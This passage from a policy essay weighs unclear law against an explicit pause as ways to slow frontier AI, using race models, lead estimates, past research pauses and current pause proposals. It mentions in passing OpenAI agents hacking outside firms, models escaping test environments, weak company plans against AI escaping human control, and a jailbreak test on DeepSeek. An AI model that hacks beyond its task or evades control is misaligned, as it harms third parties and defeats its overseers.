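The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If legal trouble cuts the lead to 0.25, the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. With *e* = 0.5, the same cut would move the leader from complete safety to a 50 percent chance of disaster.

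More competitors raise the risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. When *e* and μ are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance falls to 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five, because no team can cut its precautions in response to a close rival. AI developers have much more information than that, because public rankings compare their models within days of release.

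Armstrong and colleagues offered the model as a simplification, and several of its assumptions are open to question. Critics object that precautions do not always slow a developer down, because its system needs some kinds of safety to work at all. An AI system that ignores instructions or deletes a customer's files, for example, is a bad product. Trout, reviewing the economics of accidents, adds that when products are close substitutes, companies may compete for customers by making theirs safer, and can even spend too much on safety.

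That argument applies mainly to harms that customers suffer and can see. A developer wins few customers by preventing a disaster that would affect people who aren't its customers, and Trout expects competition among frontier developers to distort their research spending. The race model is therefore more persuasive for catastrophic risks than for everyday reliability.

The assumption of a single finish line is harder to defend, because frontier developers have repeatedly lost and regained the lead. If developers expect this to continue, a smaller lead gives them less reason to cut precautions than the model implies. The model fits better if they think one coming system will decide the race, perhaps by speeding up its own developer's research. In either case, the exact percentages mean little outside the model. Its useful prediction is that a law that slows only the leader tends to make the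 leader less careful as well as slower.

### How far a slowed leader moves the frontier

The effect on frontier delay follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead of its nearest rival, and legal trouble slows the leader by *d* months without affecting the rival. The leader then reaches the next capability *d* months late, and the rival reaches it *g* months after the leader originally would have. The world gets the capability from whichever arrives first:

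frontier delay = the smaller of *d* and *g*

The leader's remaining lead is *g* − *d*, which is negative if the rival has overtaken it.

| Delay to the leader | Frontier delay if the lead was 6 months | Position afterwards | Frontier delay if the lead was 3 months | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | Leader 3 months ahead | 3 months | Level |
| 6 months | 6 months | Level | 3 months | Rival 3 months ahead |
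| 12 months | 6 months | Rival 6 months ahead | 3 months | Rival 9 months ahead |

If the leading developer is six months ahead of its rival, delaying only the leader by three months sets the frontier back three months and halves the lead. Delaying it by twelve months sets the frontier back only six months, because the rival takes the lead at that point. Any delay beyond the length of the lead puts the rival further ahead without slowing the frontier any more.

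The relevant lead depends on which companies the law affects. The June 2026 export order applied only to Anthropic, whose nearest rivals were other American laboratories, so even a long order might have delayed the frontier by only weeks. A copyright ruling against training would affect every American developer, so *g* would be the gap between the best American model and the best model from elsewhere.

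The formula assumes that the rival makes progress on its own. But followers often learn from a leader's published methods, and can train their models on the output of a stronger one (*distillation*), so they have less to copy if the leader slows down. If the rival is delayed by a fraction *k* of the leader's delay *d*, it arrives after *g* + *kd* months, and the frontier delay is the smaller of *d* and *g* + *kd*.

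Consider a leader that is six months ahead of its rival and is delayed by twelve months. If the rival is delayed by a quarter as much, it arrives nine months after the leader would have arrived without the delay. If the rival is delayed by half as much, both arrive after twelve months, and the frontier is delayed by the full year. The AI Futures Project's estimate that a follower would need about a year to catch up with a stopped leader fits the second case fairly well. A rival that depends entirely on the leader's models is delayed as much as the leader, so the lead stays the same.

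A shortage of chips also lengthens the time a rival needs, especially if each new level of capability takes much more computing than the last. US export controls are meant to produce such a shortage in China. Chinese companies have partly got around them by renting chips in Southeast Asia, but capacity still seems tight. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the model's weights, which would let other companies run it on their own chips.

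Moonshot's shortage was of chips for serving customers, and it does not show how short the company was of chips for training. A chip limit delays the frontier only by holding back the rival's next model. By the time K3 appeared, Moonshot had trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### How close the rivals are

Estimates of the United States' current lead over China range from about three to ten months. Most compare open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This comparison is a reasonable stand-in because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models.

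| Estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, mid-2026 | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

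*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days an open model took to match a score a closed model had already reached. Epoch AI used its index of many tests and found that the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024.

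*How far behind are open models?* gives the longest estimates of the lag. Across 17 benchmarks, it found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident when the questions leak into its training data, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to general ability.

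Experts disagreed as widely about the gap when Kimi K3 came out. An unnamed Anthropic executive had just put the company's models 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese rivals. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the model-ranking site Arena, thought open models might now be only two or three months behind. Both estimates appear in 观察者网's *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the gap could shrink to weeks.

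A short lag in time can still be a large gap in ability when the frontier is moving fast. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's later model, scored 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). These comparisons use released models, so the true lead is longer if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

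On these figures, a year's delay to every American developer would delay the frontier by three to ten months if Chinese developers work independently, and by more if they depend on American models. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Moonshot unveiled K3 about five weeks after the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's two best models. The order did not slow Moonshot, but it cannot have caused the launch either, since training a model of that size takes longer than five weeks.

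### Whether the rivals are less careful

The worry about a takeover depends on the followers being less careful than the leaders. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or D−, but so did the American companies xAI and Meta. The grades rest largely on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests its models thoroughly but publishes little would get a low grade.

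Direct tests suggest a larger difference. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak on several models. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center is part of a government that wants American AI to win customers from Chinese rivals, and the Chinese and American models have both changed since. Still, so wide a gap is hard to explain by bias in the choice of test.

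Open-weight models also become dangerous as they improve, even if their developers are careful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Closed models can do similar things, but their developers can monitor customers and cut off abusers.

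The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that the leading developers are not reliably careful, which weakens the case for protecting their lead. The Future of Life Institute's highest grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D on its plans for preventing an AI from escaping human control.

A law that favours large companies does not always favour careful ones. Google and Facebook gained most when websites dropped vendors under the GDPR, and French regulators later fined both for breaking rules on tracking visitors. Google was fined €100 million in 2020 and €150 million in 2022. In Texas, however, the larger drillers had better records, and the insurance rule moved production to them because premiums depended on those records. Data protection law had no such mechanism, and neither do the copyright suits against AI developers.

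If the leaders are only slightly more careful than their rivals, a change of leader adds little risk during development. The change could still matter after release. When the US government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for every customer. No developer could do the same with an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

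## What explicit pauses in research have achieved

The sixth premise is that an explicit pause would do no better than unclear law. No government has declared a pause on building frontier AI, so the evidence has to come from other pauses and restrictions. Scientists and governments have paused or restricted several kinds of biological research since the 1970s, and in 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. Much less money was at stake in these cases than in frontier AI.

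### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making *recombinant DNA*. They usually copied the result inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. Some biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying a gene from a cancer virus might escape. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of scientists to decide what to do.

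In July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Researchers could still work with other animal DNA, but the eleven signers urged them not to do so lightly.

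The request had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories. The signers admitted that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested. Even so, the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Without inspections, this can only mean that no breach came to light. But scientists had little to gain from a secret breach, because they earn credit by publishing and a published paper would have exposed the experiment.

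The moratorium was to last until scientists better understood the hazards or had adequate ways to contain them. The letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975. About 150 scientists met that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks and showers, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Scientists at the meeting also realized that they could breed bacteria that barely survive outside a laboratory, which would make many experiments far safer.

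A few experiments stayed off limits, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The moratorium delayed most of the others by about seven months. Some took longer to resume because they needed special rooms or the weakened bacteria.

There is no sign that the forbidden work moved to another country during those seven months, since the appeal was addressed to scientists everywhere. Some of it did move because of the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued in 1976. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a military laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene because the work required the strictest level of containment. Its competitor Genentech, co-founded by one of the letter's signers, made human insulin the same year using chemically synthesized genes, which faced much lighter rules.

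The guidelines lasted far longer than the delay. NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when it put forward a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

### Dangerous viruses, 2014–17

Some virologists give viruses new abilities to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics of this *gain-of-function research* fear that an altered virus could escape. In 2011 two research groups enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, flu researchers responded with a voluntary moratorium that lasted about a year.

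The government imposed the next pause itself, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories. From October 2014 it withheld new federal money from projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases.) Under the terms published by HHS, the US health department, the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. Laboratories with private or foreign money could carry on, although officials asked them to stop too.

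Officials relied heavily on researchers to check their own compliance. HHS explained at the time that NIH had picked out 18 projects that might qualify and asked their leaders to judge whether the pause applied. A small group of NIH scientists advised on doubtful cases. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how these NIH scientists decided that some coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China, fell outside the definition. Some of the resulting viruses later proved more harmful to mice with human genes, and critics still dispute the decision. The definition depended on what researchers expected beforehand, so an unexpectedly dangerous result did not break the rule.

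The funding pause for gain-of-function research affected few projects. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, counted 21, 10 of which later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The pause therefore held up at most 11 of them for its full three years and two months. It ended in December 2017, when HHS issued a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). By early 2019, officials had approved new funding for both groups that had made bird flu spread between ferrets.

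Foreign laboratories could use other funders, but there is no good count of experiments that started abroad because of the American pause, so it is hard to say whether any work moved.

### The new restrictions on pathogen research

In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and 40 projects stopped. According to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others studied antibodies.

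A permanent policy followed in July 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calling it "an explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research." The policy applies to all pathogens and bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including making a pathogen more contagious, helping it evade the immune system, and rebuilding an extinct one such as the 1918 flu virus. An independent board will review any project that might be covered, which used to be the funding agency's job. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and access to new federal life-science funding for five years.

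The policy's purpose is explicit, but its scope is unclear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear its vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could be either too loose or too strict. Researchers have to weigh risks against benefits before they apply for funding, and they cannot easily tell which experiments the government will forbid.

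Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to publish detailed guidance. As of September, the 40 projects were still on hold. 虎嗅网 notes that the government would need a new law to control privately funded work. For researchers outside the seven categories, this explicit ban has much the same effect as an unclear law, because they have to guess whether it applies to them and could lose their funding if they guess wrong.

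### Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them valuable for research and possibly for treatment. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, by a method that destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells), but not for creating or studying new ones.

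The policy did not restrict private, state or local money. It was more permissive in one respect, because the previous administration had invited applications for stem-cell grants but never awarded any. Many scientists still regarded it as a restriction, since most of the existing lines contained traces of mouse cells and were of little use for developing treatments. A laboratory that worked on both approved and unapproved lines had to keep the two physically and organizationally separate. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

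Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect on American research. They counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, and did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. RNA interference research also took off in the United States in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. If the American share fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

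| Period | American follow-up research on stem cells, compared with what the other field would predict |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The recovery came mostly from scientists who could work around the limits. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about 33 percent on average but almost fully recovered after 2003. At other American institutions it fell by about 46 percent and recovered only partly. Private money explains much of the difference. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State money came too late to start the recovery, because New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so only in December 2005.

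Foreign partners also helped American scientists work around the restrictions. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number by Americans alone fell the most. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had more permissive rules, so an American scientist could leave the restricted part of a project to a colleague there.

Foreign laboratories do not seem to have made up for the missing American work. Apart from the American shortfall, Furman and colleagues found no significant change in stem-cell research relative to research on RNA interference. American and foreign laboratories had published similar numbers of stem-cell papers before 2001, so if foreign output continued on its path, a 59 percent American shortfall would have left the world with about 30 percent fewer papers than expected in 2002–03. Little of the work shifted abroad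 even though it was legal elsewhere, probably because only a few laboratories in the world could grow the cells.

These estimates follow research that built on the early papers, so they miss scientists who started new lines of research. When Furman and colleagues instead used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002–03. They trust this comparison less, because laboratories could easily switch from human embryonic stem cells to adult or animal ones.

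The fall in 2001 is the most interesting result to compare with legal uncertainty. A paper takes six months to a year to appear, so most of the work published that year began before Bush announced his policy in August. After the disputed election of 2000, scientists did not know what the rules would be, and the new administration froze all the applications that NIH had invited. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy, may have discouraged research. If so, several months of uncertainty discouraged research almost as much as the explicit limits that followed.

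But the legal doubt came with a de facto moratorium on federal grants, so its own effect is uncertain. Scientists also expected an answer within months, so they had more reason to wait than AI developers have in the copyright suits.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. The order applied to one company and one service, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. OpenAI shut out Italian users itself, so the authority could check compliance by visiting the site.

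The block ended four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's demands. The company added an age check for Italians and a form that Europeans could use to object to training on their data.

Italy's block on ChatGPT did not stop OpenAI from building new models. The best evidence of its effects concerns programmers, whose work economists can follow day by day on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a first analysis, compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Italian users who belonged to an organization became about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two working days of the block, but their releases then recovered.

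Kreitmeir and Raschky did not find the same result in their second analysis, which replaced the first. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. Over four working days, the block had no significant effect on Italians' output overall. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. The earlier estimate had depended on software releases, which only about 2 percent of the users made on a given day.

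A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), did find a loss of output. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole block. During the block, programmers in Italy produced 6.4 percent less, measured by new projects and code contributions, and took up new programming languages less often. The effect of losing a useful tool may take more than a few days to appear, but the two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output. Neither can show a lasting effect, because access returned so soon.

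Some people got around the block with tools such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which let them appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated in their first analysis that Italian searches for VPNs were about 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day of the block. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides people's locations, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, which may explain why evasion did not make up for the whole loss.

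### Why some effects faded and others lasted

In these cases the delay lasted until the pause ended or researchers found another way to do the same work. The stem-cell limits were in force for more than seven years, but the leading universities needed only about three to replace the federal money. Virologists whose projects had no other funder had to wait for the government to resume funding. Biologists had no alternative in 1974, because their colleagues abroad had received the same request, but that moratorium lasted only seven months.

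The lasting effects also came from adaptation, here by institutions. Scientists found new money and partners, which gradually reduced the delay, while funders wrote review procedures that outlasted it. The recombinant DNA guidelines have lasted half a century, and the 2014 pause was replaced by advance review of risky virus projects. Europe's undeclared halt on genetically modified crops left behind labelling and tracing rules.

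The recombinant DNA and virus pauses produced these procedures because someone had specified at the start what had to exist before work could resume. The stem-cell limits set no conditions for researchers to meet. They ended when a new president took office, leaving separate laboratories and private institutes rather than a better way of judging the research.

An unresolved lawsuit does not require a developer to learn more about the risks of its models, and even the *Bartz* settlement did not require this of Anthropic. Explicit pauses did more to make researchers study risks, even when the delay was short.

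### How much agreement a pause needs

The recombinant DNA moratorium fits fairly well with the view that pauses hold only where few people can do the work and those people already agree. Only a few groups had the technique, and several of the field's leaders signed the letter calling for the moratorium. But other scientists complied even though they protested, so it was enough for them to accept that they would lose their colleagues' respect if they broke it.

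The virus and stem-cell cases are evidence against the view that a pause needs the agreement of the people it restricts. Many of the scientists opposed the restrictions, which held because the government controlled the grants. OpenAI had not asked for the block in Italy either, but it complied because defying the regulator could have put its European business at risk. A pause can hold without agreement if someone controls something the work depends on, such as money, materials or access to customers.

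The first half of the view has more support. The government could write individually to the leaders of 18 virus projects. The Italian authority had to deal with only one company, though thousands of users could look for a way around the block. A pause can fail when a technique is cheap and widely available, as happened with gene editing of human embryos. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to use the technique to start pregnancies before resolving the safety questions. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos, although most scientists in the field had agreed to wait.

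Frontier AI resembles the successful cases in that few groups can do the work, in this case about half a dozen American companies. But its commercial stakes are much higher. In 1975 the scientists at Asilomar could point to no practical use for recombinant DNA, and the virus projects had little to sell. OpenAI lost only the Italian market, for four weeks.

The American government restricted biology research mainly through its control of grants. That approach would have little effect on frontier AI developers, who fund their training runs with money from investors and customers. Private money mattered most in stem-cell research, where it roughly matched federal funding in the years after 2001, enough to let the best-connected scientists avoid the limits.

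## An explicit pause on frontier AI set against unclear law

A pause on frontier AI would have to bind competing companies that fund their own research, some of them from rival countries. No government has tried to impose one, but by December 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for limits on AI development, and several members of Congress had written bills that could set such limits.

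### What a pause would need

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause frontier AI development, according to Axios. It expected to slow down or temporarily stop if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists its conditions: well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, check on one another, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

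The threshold determines which work developers have to stop. Computing power is the easiest to measure, because an inspector can count the chips before a training run begins. But better methods let developers build stronger models with the same computing power, so a fixed limit becomes less strict every year. Tests for dangerous abilities measure the danger more directly, although developers can run them only on a model they have already built. A 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett relies on such tests. Felstead (2025) describes the scheme in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. When a model fails, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones, and competitors do the same once notified. They resume after they have investigated the dangerous ability and met agreed safety thresholds.

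A pause also has to cover every developer near the frontier. Anthropic wrote that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to deliberate. OpenAI's halt to training in July 2026, after its agents hacked outside firms, did not bind other developers. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A rival less than six weeks behind could overtake it during the longer delay.

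Developers will not stop for long unless they can see that the others have stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every frontier company to accept *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists with nearly the same access as internal risk staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Checking a foreign competitor is harder. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites can find it but cannot show whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

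A pause also requires someone to decide when work can resume. Anthropic concedes that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to judge when a model is too dangerous to build or release.

### Where the proposals stand

The 1,224 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wanted the ability to brake if it became necessary, The Decoder explains, but they did not ask for a pause. They signed as individuals, though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

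In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic had been more open to pausing in June, when it wanted the world to have the option.

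On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. They suggest measuring this by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A lower figure means a better model. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

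Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Developers also improve models through *reinforcement learning*, which trains them on tasks using rewards, so a company could stay within the limit during pretraining and add abilities afterwards.

Members of Congress have gone further than the companies. The table covers four bills.

| Bill | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
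|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence; a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; power to block a release; limits on the growth of capabilities; liability for harm to third parties | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before the release of any advanced model; testing by independent organizations | Introduced in the Senate |
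| FRONTIER Act | Testing by independent organizations; power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |

Details of the Sanders bill come from Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, and details of the other three bills come mainly from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It comes closest to regulating development, because it alone would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing and other resources go into them. The other two mainly govern release, so a company could still use a model internally to build the next one.

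Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory working at full speed could pass every milestone in that time. The bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January.

### The case for relying on unclear law

Unclear law can slow AI development without agreement among developers. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no laboratory stopped, because none could be confident that the others would. A single author, injured customer or data protection office can start proceedings against a company without the agreement of its rivals or Congress.

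Much of this law already exists, while the bills do not yet bind anyone. From 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. It is uncertain how the new rules apply to general-purpose models, so every developer selling in Europe will have a new legal risk to consider. The directive compensates only individuals, so it would not have helped a company such as Hugging Face recover its losses from the July hack.

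The best argument for unclear law is that it gives companies no fixed limit to design around. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just under the limits, and the government had to rewrite the rules a year later. A limit on perplexity or computing power would invite the same response. Under a general duty of care, a court asks what a careful developer would have done, and the answer can change as the technology does, so a company cannot be sure that a judge will accept a clever workaround.

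Legal uncertainty is easy to create, but that is only a modest advantage because it has not yet delayed a frontier model. Developers kept training through the copyright suits, the AI Act's first year and the June export order.

### Why unclear law is a poor instrument

Unclear law is poorly targeted at the risks of frontier AI. The copyright suits concern how developers obtained their training data, not whether a model can attack computer networks or escape its test environment, and the most expensive one ended with Anthropic paying for pirated books. The cost of a suit closed a harmless legal research tool, while much more capable models continued. Health-care companies may have good reason to wait for clear liability rules, but they could benefit from AI without advancing the frontier.

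Legal pressure can also disappear quickly. An appeal court could rule that training on copyrighted books is fair use, which would remove much of the risk in dozens of suits. The government lifted its export order against Anthropic after less than three weeks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were considering in September. It would create a federal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, so one vote could remove the state rules that companies most often describe as a burden. A government can lift an explicit pause just as quickly, but it has to do so openly, and critics can use the pause's own terms to judge whether it is time to lift it.

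Another objection to unclear law, this one on principle, is that people should be able to find out what the law requires of them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who keeps rules secret, writes them unintelligibly or changes them constantly has failed to make law at all. American courts enforce a version of this idea. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside a regulator's findings of indecency against the Fox and ABC networks because the regulator had not given them fair notice of a change in policy.

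Unclear AI law differs from ordinary negligence, which its defenders can cite as another vague standard that doctors and drivers live with. Courts have spent generations working out what careful driving means, and nobody keeps the standard vague to discourage driving. An official who left AI law unclear to slow companies down could not admit it without losing public support and perhaps the first court case. The unpublished US review framework already raises this problem.

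### The case for a pause

An explicit pause can target the risky work itself and require companies to use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

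A shared limit also changes what each company gains by racing. Wioletta Dziuda and colleagues model a race in which being first brings enormous rewards. Adding firms makes the race faster and riskier, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm can sometimes benefit by credibly committing to slower and safer development, but rivals have no reason to ease off in response to a promise they cannot check. A verified pause differs most from a lawsuit in this respect, because a lawsuit leaves each company guessing how its competitors will respond.

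### Rivals abroad

Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Chinese models are perhaps three to ten months behind American ones, so a year's halt in the United States alone could give China the lead.

One reply is to keep a national pause shorter than the lead. This limits the damage, but it also limits the pause to a few months, and nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. Tighter controls on chips could lengthen the lead. A more ambitious reply is a joint pause with China. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A joint pause would require much more, including inspectors from both governments who could tell training from ordinary use inside each other's data centres. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause in one country but weaker against a joint pause,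 which would mainly be difficult to agree and verify.

### Progress stored up in unused computing power

Companies would probably keep buying chips during a pause, so they could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Critics call this a *compute overhang*. Gan's scenario, in which a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, shows how much of the delay the overhang could undo.

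| Length of the halt | Delay to the last milestone if chip purchases continue | Delay if chip purchases stop too |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 24 months |

The loss is proportionally largest for short pauses. After a 12-month halt, the laboratory moves through each stage twice as fast, so safety researchers have half as long to study each new model. During the halt, unused chips accumulate, and researchers can also prepare data and design better methods.

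Freezing chip purchases would prevent the build-up, but it would hurt customers, who need the same chips. It would be simpler to limit how the laboratory resumes research. If it could devote only a quarter of its former share of computing to research after a year's halt, it would have no more computing for research than at the start, even with four times as many chips. The full year's delay would last as long as the limit did. The SAFE AI Act could impose such a rule through its bounds on the growth of inputs. The objection therefore counts against a halt that ends all at once, but much less against a lasting speed limit, which is closer to what Amodei proposes.

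A developer that holds back money during a lawsuit could spend it quickly once the case ends, just as it could after an explicit pause. A pause could include limits on that spending, but no court would impose them.

### Constitutional challenge

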